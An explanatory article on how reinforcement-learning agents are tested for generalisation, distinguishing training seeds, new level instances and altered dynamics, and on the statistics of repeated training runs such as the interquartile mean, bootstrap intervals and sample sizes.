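# Staged generalisation testing in reinforcement learning across seeds, instances and altered dynamics

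## How agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone well. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward on later attempts. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) lists successes in Atari games, StarCraft, the magnetic control of fusion plasmas and the navigation of stratospheric balloons, but also observes that agents typically cannot transfer to settings even slightly different from the one they trained in.

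A tester can look for failures to generalise by repeating the training with a new random seed, giving the agent a situation it has not met, or changing how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another.

### States, actions and returns

A robot on a small grid of squares might earn 10 points for reaching a charger and lose points for moving. Two routes lead to the charger. The robot loses 4 points in total on the short one, which runs beside a drop, and 8 on the long one, which stays well clear of it.

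The state is the robot's square, and an action is a step up, down, left or right. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square to the end of the run, and the return is the total reward the robot collects in that episode. The short route gives a return of 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route gives 10 − 8 = 2. The policy is the rule the robot learns in training for choosing an action from what it observes. If every step moves the robot in the direction it chose, the best policy takes the short route.

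Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it as a tuple, which is simply an ordered list of parts:

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R is the reward function, which gives a number for each step. T describes the dynamics of the environment, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The function p gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

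A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average, over many episodes, of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

up to the end of the episode. The average is needed because chance can enter through the starting state, the policy's own choices and the dynamics. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal in just these terms: choose the policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible.

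In practice, many agents observe only part of the state, as when a robot's camera cannot capture what is round a corner, so the policy has to work from observations. Many training algorithms also discount rewards, giving less weight to those that arrive later. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents for Atari games usually do better when they train on the discounted sum of rewards, although researchers score them on the undiscounted sum.

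### Testing where the agent trained

For a long time, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. Kirk and colleagues point out that two of the most popular test suites work this way: a collection of Atari games and a set of simulated robots built on the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) described the practice as customary and thought it gave little insight into how well an agent generalises. Researchers who train image classifiers, by contrast, routinely test them on images held back from training.

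Scoring an agent in the environment where it trained makes sense in classical reinforcement learning, which studies an agent that keeps learning in a single environment. Machado and colleagues even recommended skipping a separate test phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, because an agent ought to perform well while it learns. If a robot will only ever work on one unchanging grid, its score on that grid is a fair measure of its performance, but not a reliable sign of how it would do elsewhere.

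A high score on the training map does not show that an agent can generalise, because very different policies can earn the same score. A robot that has learned to find chargers and one that replays a fixed list of moves can both collect 6 points on the training grid, but the second would walk into a wall on any other map.

An agent could score well on some Atari games by memorising moves, because the original emulator had no randomness and the same moves always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It records the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one so far. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent that chooses its moves from the screen. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", under which the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating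 the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell to 3,123.

Adding randomness to a test catches an agent that replays a fixed list of actions, but not a neural network that has memorised its training levels in a more flexible way. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this with simple mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1, and agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 both reached it on their training mazes. On mazes that neither group had seen, the first group averaged −0.6 or −0.1, depending on the type of network, and the second averaged 1.9 or 2.1. When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions and random starting positions to the training mazes, the agents that had memorised them still scored well.

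In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers tossed a coin for each object in each training maze to decide whether to reverse its reward, and kept the result fixed whenever that maze came up again. An object worth collecting in one maze might be worth avoiding in the next, so no rule about objects could carry over to a new maze. Agents trained on 10 such mazes still scored 2.1 in training, but they scored −0.4 or −0.6 on unseen mazes.

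The old habit of testing agents on the same environments they trained on probably also slowed the search for ways to prevent memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues remark that deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) rarely borrowed the standard techniques for this from the rest of machine learning. They presume this is because such techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

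### Contexts and zero-shot testing

To test an agent somewhere new, one first has to define "somewhere new". The usual tool is the contextual MDP, a family of decision problems that share a structure and differ in the value of one extra variable, the context. The context can be a seed from which a generator builds a level, a label, or a set of parameters such as gravity and friction. Kirk and colleagues require it to stay fixed during an episode, so that it can change only between episodes. They write the family as

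(S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c))

where C is the set of possible contexts and p(c) says how often each one comes up. S′ is the set of underlying states, meaning everything about the situation apart from the context. O is the set of observations, and φ determines what the agent observes in a given state and context. The context may affect the rewards, the dynamics, the starting state and the observations, while the set of actions stays the same. Once c has a definite value, what remains is an ordinary MDP. That single version of the environment is an instance.

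For the robot, the context might be a map number and a measure of how slippery the floor is. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from heating. A controller trained to hold one building at 22°C might be tested at 18°C in the same building, which changes its goal, or at 22°C in a different building, which changes the physics.

How well an agent can perform depends a good deal on whether it can observe the context. Biedenkapp gives a toy case in which the context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point only when the two differ. An agent that sees the context can earn the point every time, but one that does not see it cannot tell which action is right on its first move. If both contexts are equally common, it can average at most half a point on that move. If it had a memory and a second move, it could work out the context from its first reward.

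The tester now picks two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. In Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, the standard choice is 200 level seeds for training and the full range of seeds for testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) instead trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 onwards, so the two sets do not overlap. It also reports Atari results, so the older style of test is still used alongside the newer one. *Building2Building* (2026) lists Procgen among the main benchmarks for generalisation, along with suites based on Minecraft and on robot manipulation, and criticises the fact that nearly all such benchmarks are either video games or robotics tasks.

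A test is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test instances. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* traces the name to allowing the agent "zero practice shots". Work on transfer learning and meta-learning usually gives the agent several episodes to adjust to the new context. Cobbe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, that was not zero-shot because it allowed up to a million time steps of extra training on the test levels. Under the definition of Kirk and colleagues, a test is still zero-shot if the agent uses memory within an episode. For example, a robot that slips once and then moves away from the drop is using its existing policy.

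Kirk and colleagues defend this strict condition on practical grounds, though it may look artificial for a learning system. Current agents often learn too slowly or too dangerously to be trained during deployment, and even an agent that will keep learning has to perform reasonably well from the start. A policy that works without changes is also useful when experts must audit every change.

### The generalisation gap

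With two sets of contexts there are two averages. Write J(π, train) for the expected return of policy π averaged over the training contexts, and J(π, test) for the same average over the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

GenGap(π) = J(π, train) − J(π, test)

Suppose the robot trains on 200 maps and reaches the charger in 90% of episodes on those maps, but in 70% of episodes on maps it has never seen. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average returns are 0.9 and 0.7, and the gap is 0.2. The older kind of test would have measured only the 90% success rate.

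A small gap between training and test success is sometimes a good sign, but a policy that has learned nothing can also have one. For example, a policy that picks every move at random might reach the charger in 5% of its episodes on the training maps. If the same generator produces the test maps, the policy will reach the charger in about 5% of episodes there too, because it has learned nothing that would make the training maps easier. Its gap will be close to zero, so a ranking based only on the gap would place it above the robot that succeeds 70% of the time.

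The gap can also mislead in the other direction. If the test maps are harder than the training maps, even the random policy may drop from 5% to 2%, a 3-point gap that isn't caused by memorisation. Kirk and colleagues therefore want test performance to come first, with the gap as a supplement. They still see a use for the gap. One algorithm might score slightly higher than another on the test set but have a much larger gap, and someone about to use one of them in an unfamiliar setting could reasonably choose the one with the smaller gap. It is best to publish both the training and test averages, so that readers can work out the gap and also see whether the policy is any good.

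Both averages are estimates from a limited number of episodes. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows a common procedure. The researchers sample 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside it. They run each trained agent for 10 episodes per context and average the returns within each set. They repeat the process for 10 training seeds, because results may vary by chance from one training run to another.

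That recipe varies several things at once, which the robot's grid can show separately. A new training seed would change the random numbers used in learning, such as those that set the neural network's initial weights and the moves the robot tries, but the grid would stay the same. A new map would move the walls, the drop or the charger, but each step would still take the robot in the chosen direction. A more slippery floor would keep the map the same but change where a step takes the robot, so a move along the short route might now end in the drop.

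## Telling seeds, instances and dynamics apart

A paper may report that an agent succeeded "on 100 new seeds", but what this result shows depends on what the seeds were used for. A random seed is the number a computer uses to start a sequence of apparently random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Reinforcement learning experiments use random numbers in at least three places, and researchers often call the starting number "the seed" in all of them.

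### Three kinds of random seed

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used three separate seeds in an experiment on a small grid, where an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. The training seed fixed the neural network's initial weights, the order in which the agent visited its training maps and the random choices it made while learning. The level seed fixed the walls and the starting positions of the agent and the objects. A third seed controlled the randomness in each test episode. It matters because the trained policy only gives a probability for each action, and the program then draws one at random, so the same policy can pick up the ball on one attempt and miss it on the next. In other environments, slippery floors or dice rolls add more randomness.

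Suppose a robot reaches its charger on 90 of 100 new seeds. If these are training seeds, the researchers trained 100 robots on one map and 90 of them learned the way, which shows how reliably the learning algorithm works. If they are chance seeds, one robot made 100 attempts on one map, which shows how consistently it performs there. If they are level seeds, one robot tried 100 maps it had never seen, which is evidence that its policy generalises. Someone who wants to use the robot in an unfamiliar building needs the result on new maps, though that result comes from a single training run, which may have been lucky.

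In *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, "new seeds" means new worlds. *TANDEM* trained one policy per method, all with training seed 42, on about 12,000 generated worlds, then compared the policies on 100 other worlds built from seeds 201 to 300. It states that it gave up repeated training runs to use more worlds, and that the comparison depends on that single training seed. A statistical test over the 100 worlds can show that one trained policy beats another, but not that one training method usually beats the other.

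Other experiments vary both seeds and instances. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained each of their robot navigation policies three times and tested the results on 1,000 maps of each type. In one passage they use "random seeds" for both the three training runs and the regular replacement of the training maps, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

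In Reveron-Fonseca's standard evaluation, the seed that generated a map also seeded the random draws of actions on it. Rerunning the evaluation would therefore have given exactly the same score, without showing how much the score depended on luck. To measure this noise, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved policy three more times with different seeds for the action draws. Two level seeds can also produce the same layout, so Reveron-Fonseca compared the layouts themselves and removed the repeats.

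### Chance events and instances

A seed can fix every slip of the robot's wheels, so one could argue that a particular series of slips is an instance, just as a map is. Kirk and colleagues accept that the seed could, in theory, be treated as part of the context, which would turn every random environment into a set of deterministic ones. They decide against this because nobody controls chance in the real world. The robot's owner can choose the building but not when its wheels will slip, so a test should draw the slips at random.

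Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line elsewhere. They define an instance i as a deterministic function from a sequence of actions to everything that follows from it:

τᵢ(a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) = the states, observations and rewards up to time t

An agent that takes the same sequence of actions twice on the same instance gets the same result both times. The possible sequences form a tree, with one branch for each possible action at each step. With four actions and 10 steps, the tree has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, and the instance fixes the result of each path in advance.

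On a map where the robot slips on one step in ten, the two definitions count instances differently. Kirk and colleagues count the map as one instance, however often the robot tries it. Bertran and colleagues count each fresh draw of the slips as another instance, so a second attempt on the same map could count as a test on an unseen one. The definitions agree in the long run because, as Bertran and colleagues prove, averaging over independently drawn instances gives back the original probabilities, here a slip on one step in ten.

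Bertran and colleagues' definition fits the problem they study, training on a limited set of recurring levels. They prove that such training can favour a policy that recognises its level over one that has learned the general rules. If a program resets the chance seed to the same value whenever it loads a level, the slips become as predictable as the walls, and a policy can memorise both. The original Atari emulator is an extreme case. It had no randomness and, as Machado and colleagues note, started each game in the same state, so an entire game was a single instance under Bertran and colleagues' definition.

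Kirk and colleagues' definition is more useful for describing a test because it separates what a tester can choose from what happens by chance. Under it, the instance is the map or the setting of the physical parameters, and a slip is a chance event within that instance. This only works if the seed for chance events changes between episodes, which is worth checking in the code.

### Changed dynamics

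The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), have changed between training and testing if

T_train(s′ | s, a) ≠ T_test(s′ | s, a)

for some next state, in a state and after an action that can actually come up. The state and the action must be the same on both sides. A robot that ends up in a new part of the grid because it started somewhere else, or because it chose another move, has not met new dynamics. If a step to the right always worked in training but sends the robot over the drop one time in ten during the test, it has.

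Whether a new map changes the dynamics depends on what counts as the state. If the state is only the robot's square, a new map with a wall to the right of square 7 changes the dynamics, because a step to the right from there used to reach square 8 and now leaves the robot where it is. Nearly every new map would then count as a change of dynamics, and the distinction between new instances and altered dynamics would be useless.

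The usual solution is to include the layout in the state. The same rule then holds on all maps (a step moves the robot unless a wall is in the way), and a new map is a new starting state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats any layout fixed at the start of an episode as part of the initial state. Kirk and colleagues likewise list the levels of Procgen as variation in state and appearance, not in dynamics.

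In a contextual MDP, a new map and a new level of friction are both new contexts, so strictly speaking both produce new instances. The two cases are easier to tell apart if "test on new instances" refers only to contexts that leave the transition rule unchanged, and "changed dynamics" refers to contexts that alter it.

Tests that alter the dynamics are much less common. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation and found that 42 could vary the starting state, but only 19 could vary the dynamics. One varied the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A good score on a "generalisation benchmark" is therefore more likely to reflect performance on new layouts than on new physics.

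### Inside or outside the training range

A tester also has to ask whether the training covered the test condition. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the usual definitions. The test contexts must differ from the training contexts, but their ranges may overlap. The test measures interpolation if all the test values fall within the limits of the training values, and extrapolation if they all fall outside. The paper's own contexts include pendulum length, car power and the torso mass of a four-legged robot.

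With two parameters, a test can also combine values that never occurred together in training. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. In each training episode, one of the two is fixed at 1 and the other takes a value from 0.5 to 1. The policy therefore trains with low friction and with weak gravity, but never with both at once.

| Friction | Gravity | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
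| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction only |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

Kirk and colleagues call the new combination "combinatorial interpolation". It is harder than ordinary interpolation because the policy had no chance to learn how the two parameters interact. If both had varied freely in training, testing at (0.8, 0.8) would have been ordinary interpolation.

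Kirk and colleagues describe this category in two ways that don't quite match. In one description, each value has appeared in training, but not in that combination. In the other, the test point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. In this example the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), which contains (0.8, 0.8) but not (0.5, 0.5). They offer (0.5, 0.5) as an example of a new combination, but it would count as extrapolation under the second description. Publishing the actual values avoids this ambiguity.

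Neighbouring level seeds can produce completely different maps, so level 201 is not "just outside" levels 0 to 199 in any meaningful sense. Kirk and colleagues therefore point out that when a generator is controlled only by a seed, the only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. Testing interpolation or extrapolation between maps requires a property that can be measured or set, such as corridor width or the number of obstacles.

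*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) reports all three kinds of test on two simulated tasks. In Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, the researchers varied gravity and string length. In Walker, where a two-legged figure has to walk, they varied gravity and joint strength. With both parameters inside their training ranges, the methods scored 0.92–0.97 across the two tasks. With both outside, scores fell to 0.14–0.37 on Ball-in-Cup but only to 0.70–0.78 on Walker. With one inside and one outside, the best scores were 0.68 and 0.87 respectively.

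Röder and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to milder test conditions in Walker, but the published ranges don't really support this. In both tasks, every parameter varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value in training and went as low as 0.1 times or as high as 2 times that value in the extrapolation test. Ball-in-Cup is probably more sensitive to changes in its physics, since a policy that has learned the timing of one swing can easily miss with another. How far a test lies outside the training range is therefore only a rough guide to its difficulty.

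### Borderline cases

Changing the agent's starting position does not change the dynamics, but it can create a new instance, depending on how the agent was trained. In an experiment on a 30 × 30 grid, Wibowo and colleagues moved the start from the bottom side to the right side and kept the target and obstacles in place. The new start is a new instance on the same map if the policy had only ever started at the bottom. If every training episode began on a random square, another random start is part of the chance variation already present in training.

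When friction changes from episode to episode, each episode has its own dynamics. Training this way is a form of domain randomisation, in which researchers draw the environment's parameters at random from chosen ranges. If the test draws from the same range, the policy may meet values it never saw in training, but the test is still interpolation. Calling it a test of "changed dynamics" without giving the range would overstate what it tests. If the program instead redrew friction independently at every step, there would be no new instances, because every episode would share a single transition rule with more randomness in it.

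Randomly repeated actions, such as Machado and colleagues' sticky actions, belong to the dynamics rather than the agent, because the policy still makes its choice and only the environment's response to that choice changes. The state must then include the previous action, because the next state depends on it. Repeats that occur in both training and testing are ordinary chance events under an unchanged rule, whereas repeats that occur only in testing are a change in dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues also classify random noise on an agent's actions as part of the dynamics. They use "policy implementation" for faults that alter the choice itself, such as rounding the numbers from which a network picks its action.

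A new map with the same rules is a new instance, even if objects on it move. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that shift by one square at every step. Because the rule for their movement stays the same, so do the dynamics. The dynamics would change if the obstacles began to move two squares at a time, or at random.

An opponent that behaves differently is harder to classify. From one player's point of view, the opponent's reply helps determine the next state, so the same move in the same position can now lead to a different state. Kirk and colleagues note that one can treat other players as part of the dynamics, which makes a new opponent a change of dynamics. One can also describe the game from all sides at once, in which case the rules are the same and only another player's policy has changed. Wibowo and colleagues accept either description. The one-sided view is more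 practical for testing a single policy, and it also lets a tester ask about coverage. If the agent trained against many opponents, each fixed for a whole game, then the opponent's identity is a context, and the tester can ask whether the new opponent plays like those in training.

### Changes of appearance and reward

Changes that affect neither the layout nor the way the environment responds need their own categories. For example, the walls around a robot may be repainted, or its owner may want it to go to the door instead of the charger.

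Kirk and colleagues illustrate the categories with a self-driving car. Driving in another city changes the starting state, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward. They put weather and lighting under the observation function, since the same road looks different to the car's cameras. Wibowo and colleagues instead count weather and lighting as part of the initial state if they are fixed for the episode, and reserve the observation category for changes to the sensor, such as moving the camera. They also count a moving video in the background as changed dynamics, although it doesn't affect how a robot arm moves. Because papers can label the same change differently, a tester does better to describe the change itself.

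"Appearance" is also too broad to be one test. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for image-based methods on simulated tasks with a robotic hand, using training scores they had estimated from graphs. One method, PIE-G, lost about 30% of its training performance under the harder colour changes and 81% under the harder changes of camera view. Another, SGQN, lost more under the colour changes (64%) than under the camera changes (43%).

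A change of reward can make a good policy bad even if observations and movement stay the same. In Wibowo and colleagues' grid experiment, the penalty for each step rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 points, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 points to 1. The total penalty for a 20-step detour around an obstacle therefore rose from 0.002 points to 2, more than the new penalty for a collision. A policy can't adjust to this change without information about it. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues observe that when rewards vary, the policy often needs some indication of its goal. Without one, a zero-shot test of a new reward may be impossible for any policy to pass.

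### No fixed order of difficulty

Difficulty does not always increase from new chance events to new maps to new dynamics. In the robot's grid, if the floor begins to slip on one step in a thousand, the dynamics have changed, but nearly every run along the short route will end as it did before. If the same robot has been trained only in open rooms and is then placed in a maze, it may never reach the charger.

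Jestel and colleagues measured a drop of this kind with a simulated wheeled robot. Policies trained on open maps with scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of the same type. On mazes, with the same robot and physics, they succeeded on 3.3% and crashed on almost all the rest. The difficulty of the mazes explains only part of this drop, since policies trained on mazes succeeded on 75.1% of them. The maze-trained policies transferred much better, succeeding on 84.6% of the open maps.

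The results that Wibowo and colleagues collected agree with this. Of seven methods trained on highways in a driving simulator, six lost more than 80% of their training return on new road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. On a simulated running robot, a widely used algorithm called PPO lost between 34% and 47% when random noise was added to the actions at test time, which is a change of dynamics. The size of the loss depended on the strength of the noise. The tasks and methods differ, so these figures don't show which kind of change is harder in general, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a policy that copes with changed dynamics will also cope with any new map.

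The order can also depend on the learning algorithm. In their grid experiment, Wibowo and colleagues set the obstacles moving after 250 episodes and let the agents keep learning, so they tested recovery rather than zero-shot generalisation. Of the five changes they tried, DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but PPO was harmed most by them.

Kirk and colleagues suggest a rough order of difficulty based on how well training covered the test condition, not on which part of the environment changed. They expect interpolation along a measurable quantity, such as friction, to be easiest. New combinations of separate options, such as familiar objects in unfamiliar colours, come next, followed by extrapolation along a measurable quantity. They expect the hardest tests to involve options that never appeared in training, such as a new type of object. Each further parameter outside its training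 range adds to the difficulty.

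## What repeated training runs show

Suppose a researcher trains the robot from scratch 20 times on the same grid, with a new training seed each time, and nearly all of the policies reach the charger. This supports the claim that the training method reliably produces policies that reach the charger on this grid. A single successful run would show only that the method can produce such a policy.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning agents to rats in a maze experiment. A biologist who wants to know how quickly a subspecies of rat learns a maze has to watch many rats, since any one of them may be unusually fit or lazy. An algorithm with all its settings fixed corresponds to the subspecies, and the agent from each training run corresponds to one rat.

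### What the runs have in common

Repeated runs differ only in their random numbers, so they don't show what would happen if anything else changed. All 20 robots may have memorised their moves, and another 1,000 runs on that grid would not reveal it. To find out whether a method reliably produces policies that generalise, a researcher has to both repeat the training and test each policy on unseen maps.

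The "setting" includes the program code and the hyperparameters, which are choices a researcher makes before training, such as the size of the neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. With the same network size and five runs each, the implementations had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who tested only one implementation could not have detected this difference, even if all five runs gave consistent results.

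The training seeds also have to differ between runs. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used the same training seed in five separate runs to train a simulated drone to hover, and got five identical policies, each with an average return of 18.43. Five different training seeds gave a mean return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, even though the environment seed and the test episodes stayed the same. The identical runs are good evidence that the software is reproducible, but they provide no more evidence about the training method than a single run would.

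Some researchers have proposed fixing the seeds so that everyone gets the same result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, object that this doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds, and that a fixed set of seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

### Why the best run is not a fair summary

The best score tends to rise with the number of training runs. Suppose a method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best of 5 runs will score about 56, the best of 10 about 58 and the best of 100 about 63. A laboratory with more computers could therefore report a better result for the same method.

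*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions several known codebases with a built-in search for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues found published papers that reported only the top few of several runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that selecting seeds may introduce bias through multiple comparisons, since with enough attempts, one is likely to look good by chance. Patterson and colleagues advise that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter."

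Some papers reported the highest score reached during training or across runs, while others reported the score at the end. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this difference can matter. When they scored DER, an older Atari algorithm, using the protocol behind the published results for CURL, a newer one, DER far exceeded CURL's published scores. Their own runs strongly supported DER over CURL, reversing the published comparison.

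Keeping the best run can still be sensible. Someone who needs one working robot may train ten policies and use the best, but should then test it again on fresh episodes, because luck probably raised its original score. Researchers can also treat "train ten and keep the best" as a method itself. Each trial of the method then requires ten runs, and they must repeat the whole procedure to show that it is reliable.

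### Spread between runs and uncertainty about the mean

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another popular algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so both slow learning and a poor final policy lower the score. About 30% of the PPO runs failed on a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright.

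Most of the score distributions were not bell-shaped. Some were skewed, and others had two peaks, typically one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not. Tanaka and Mahmood applied a standard normality test, and only about 32% of the distributions passed. Passing is weak evidence of a bell curve, since it means only that the test detected no clear departure from one.

Two peaks can make the usual summaries misleading. Imagine a simplified pendulum task, scored from 0 to 1,000, on which 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560, although no run scored anywhere near 560. The standard deviation s, which measures the spread between runs, is about 367. The standard error, which measures uncertainty about the mean, is

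s / √n = 367 / √100 ≈ 37

A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 490 to 630. None of the runs score in that range, though a reader could easily assume that most do. With 10,000 runs the interval would be only about 14 points wide, but 30% of the runs would still fail. More runs reduce uncertainty about the mean but not the spread between runs, which is a property of the training method.

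The standard deviation is also a poor guide here, because the range within one standard deviation of the mean, 193 to 927, leaves out the failures at 0. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in their real pendulum results.

They propose a measure based on percentiles instead. It takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs, which covers the middle 90%, and divides it by the range of scores on the task:

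min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

In the simplified pendulum task, this is (800 − 0) / 1,000, or 80%. For tasks without known maximum and minimum returns, they used the highest and lowest returns seen in their experiments.

They then compared PPO and SAC with two further algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on a suite of 48 tasks. The measure averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a reasonable level, because that was the highest value in their experiments with ordinary supervised learning. These averages cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. On the other 27, at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even at its 95th percentile. An algorithm that fails every time has a very small spread, so the measure needs a typical score, such as the median, beside it.

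It also leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which may matter most for safety. Patterson and colleagues found rare but disastrous failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a spacecraft-landing task, some agents flew off into space. In a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump over the edge at the start of every episode.

On another of their tasks, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence that a method is reliable, because they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

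Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which widens the percentile range to allow for the limited number of runs. For example, the interval might contain 90% of the policies the method would produce, with 95% confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood consider this harder to interpret than a percentile range. The two differ little with 100 runs, but with ten the tolerance interval is the better choice, because the 5th percentile of ten runs is close to the worst run.

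### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. The result was still uncomfortable for the field because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

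Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues found that small numbers of runs were still common. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see how much the results varied. Researchers often summarised this benchmark by the median score across games, using between 3 and 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating the median precisely took about 50 to 100.

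They recommended the interquartile mean, or IQM, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Take eight runs that score

0, 0, 780, 790, 800, 810, 820, 830

The ordinary mean is about 604. The IQM drops the two zeros and the two highest scores, then averages the remaining 780, 790, 800 and 810 to give 795. The IQM varies less than the median from one small sample to another, and a few extreme scores cannot dominate it as they can the mean.

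In this example, though, the IQM also leaves out all the failed runs, which made up a quarter of the total. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for scores pooled from many games, where a few very easy or nearly impossible games can distort an average. Patterson and colleagues accept that use but warn against applying the IQM to a single task, where the discarded runs may be the algorithm's real failures. Results used to show that a method is reliable need to include those runs.

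Agarwal and colleagues also wanted researchers to publish an interval with each score, calculated by a procedure called the bootstrap. For ten runs on one task, it works as follows:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean, or the IQM, of the ten scores drawn.
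3. Repeat this many times, say 10,000.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When there are several tasks, a stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each task separately. The method doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, but it can only reuse observed scores. If ten runs include no failures, none of the 10,000 resamples will either. With three runs, only ten different resamples are possible.

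Agarwal and colleagues found that stratified confidence intervals worked well on the 26 games with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. They also applied such methods to published claims about Procgen, the suite of games with generated levels. Many of the claimed improvements had only a 50–70% probability of being real on a randomly chosen game, and one had a probability of only 40–50%.

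### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation between runs, s, and the true difference between their means is d. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n).

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, which requires the observed difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So

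d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

With a spread of 5 points, the formula gives the following numbers:

| True difference between methods | Runs needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 98 |
| 1 point | 392 |

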